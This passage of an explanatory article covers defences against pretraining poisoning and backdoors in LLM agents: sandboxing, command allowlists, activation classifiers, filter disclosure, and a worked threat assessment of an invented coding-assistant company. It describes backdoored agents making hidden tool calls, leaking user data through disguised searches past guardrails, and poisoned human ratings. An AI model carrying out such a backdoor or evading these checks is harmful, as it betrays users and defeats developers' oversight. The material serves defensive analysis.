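Because a developer can't guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling an agent's actions through measures such as running it in a sandbox, giving it only the permissions it needs, allowing only listed commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. The researchers did not test these measures, but an agent that can't reach unknown servers can't download the attacker's script, whatever the trigger is.

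The developer needs to log and restrict an agent's tool calls, because checking its final answers is not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors in which the agent makes a hidden tool call while giving the user the same reply as usual. Cleaning the input doesn't help either unless the developer knows the trigger, which may look like an ordinary part of the agent's instructions. The paper also cites an attack in which an agent leaked a user's information through disguised searches, and two widely available guardrail programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it.

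Restrictions work best for narrow jobs. A gardening company's agent might only need to read orders and send templated replies. A coding agent needs to install packages and run programs, so its list of permitted actions is longer and easier to abuse. No such list would stop an agent from writing insecure code or recommending a favoured product, because those payloads use actions the agent is supposed to take. People may also approve requests for confirmation without reading them if the requests are frequent.

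A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and some needed no examples of the trigger. However, backdoors planted for research may be easier to detect than an attacker's.

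Watching for a drop in accuracy is less useful, because it could expose general damage but not most backdoors. The NSA guidance suggests that a gradual decline usually means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt one may indicate an attack.

### What developers disclose

The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method. It says that developers of large models should ideally attest to how they filter data and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. It also advises customers to consider requiring certification that a model's training data contains no known compromised data, though this offers little assurance about poison that nobody has discovered.

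Ai2 has gone further than most on the first point by publishing Olmo 3's filters. This allowed Graf and colleagues to measure what the filters let through, though they are not designed to detect planted text. Outsiders can't repeat that test on a company's private filters, so its customers depend on what the company reports. Publication also helps attackers, who can study the sources and test their text against the same filters.

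A useful disclosure would go beyond "We filter for quality" and state which kinds of poison the developer tested, how much poison the filters caught, how much clean data they removed, and whether the test covered the whole pipeline.

### Assessing an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, is building a coding assistant. It trains a base model on text from Common Crawl and a code collection downloaded from a dataset-sharing site. It then pays 50 contractors to compare 800 pairs of answers each, for a total of 40,000 ratings.

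| Entry point | Access needed | Likely survival | First check to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on crawled pages | A browser, sometimes an account | About 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus if the filters resemble Ai2's; a simple backdoor could outlast post-training | Remove comments during extraction |
| An attacker's own pages | A website | Depends on the filters; obscure claims face little competition | Record each page's domain and crawl date |
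| Downloaded code | Permission to edit a source repository or the dataset | High; public filters keep most faulty code | Compare the download with the original publisher's version |
| Ratings | A contract | Little later training to weaken it, but an attack on the assistant may need about 5% of ratings | Have a second person repeat a sample of each rater's work |

Removing comments takes almost no work, so Larkfield should do that immediately. Its first substantial spending should go on checking the code, because the product is made for coding and faults there reach customers directly. Comparing the download with the original might take an engineer a day and would reveal rows someone added to a copy, but not bugs already in the original. Larkfield should then run static analysis on the whole set and, after training, use a scanner such as CodeScan to check for the few vulnerabilities that would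 hurt its customers most.

The ratings need a different kind of check, because no single rating would look suspicious. At the rates in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, an attacker would need about 200 of Larkfield's ratings to corrupt the reward model, which one contractor could supply. Changing the assistant would take about 2,000, which would require three contractors working together.

Suppose Larkfield has a second person repeat 80 of each contractor's 800 comparisons, and honest raters disagree 25% of the time. An honest contractor would have about 20 disagreements, while one who reversed 200 of the 800 judgements would have about 30. That gap is large enough to notice, but with 50 contractors there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one honest person reaches 30 by chance. Larkfield should therefore recheck more of a suspect's work before accusing anyone. Repeating 80 comparisons per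 contractor adds 4,000 comparisons in total, which raises the cost of the ratings by 10%.
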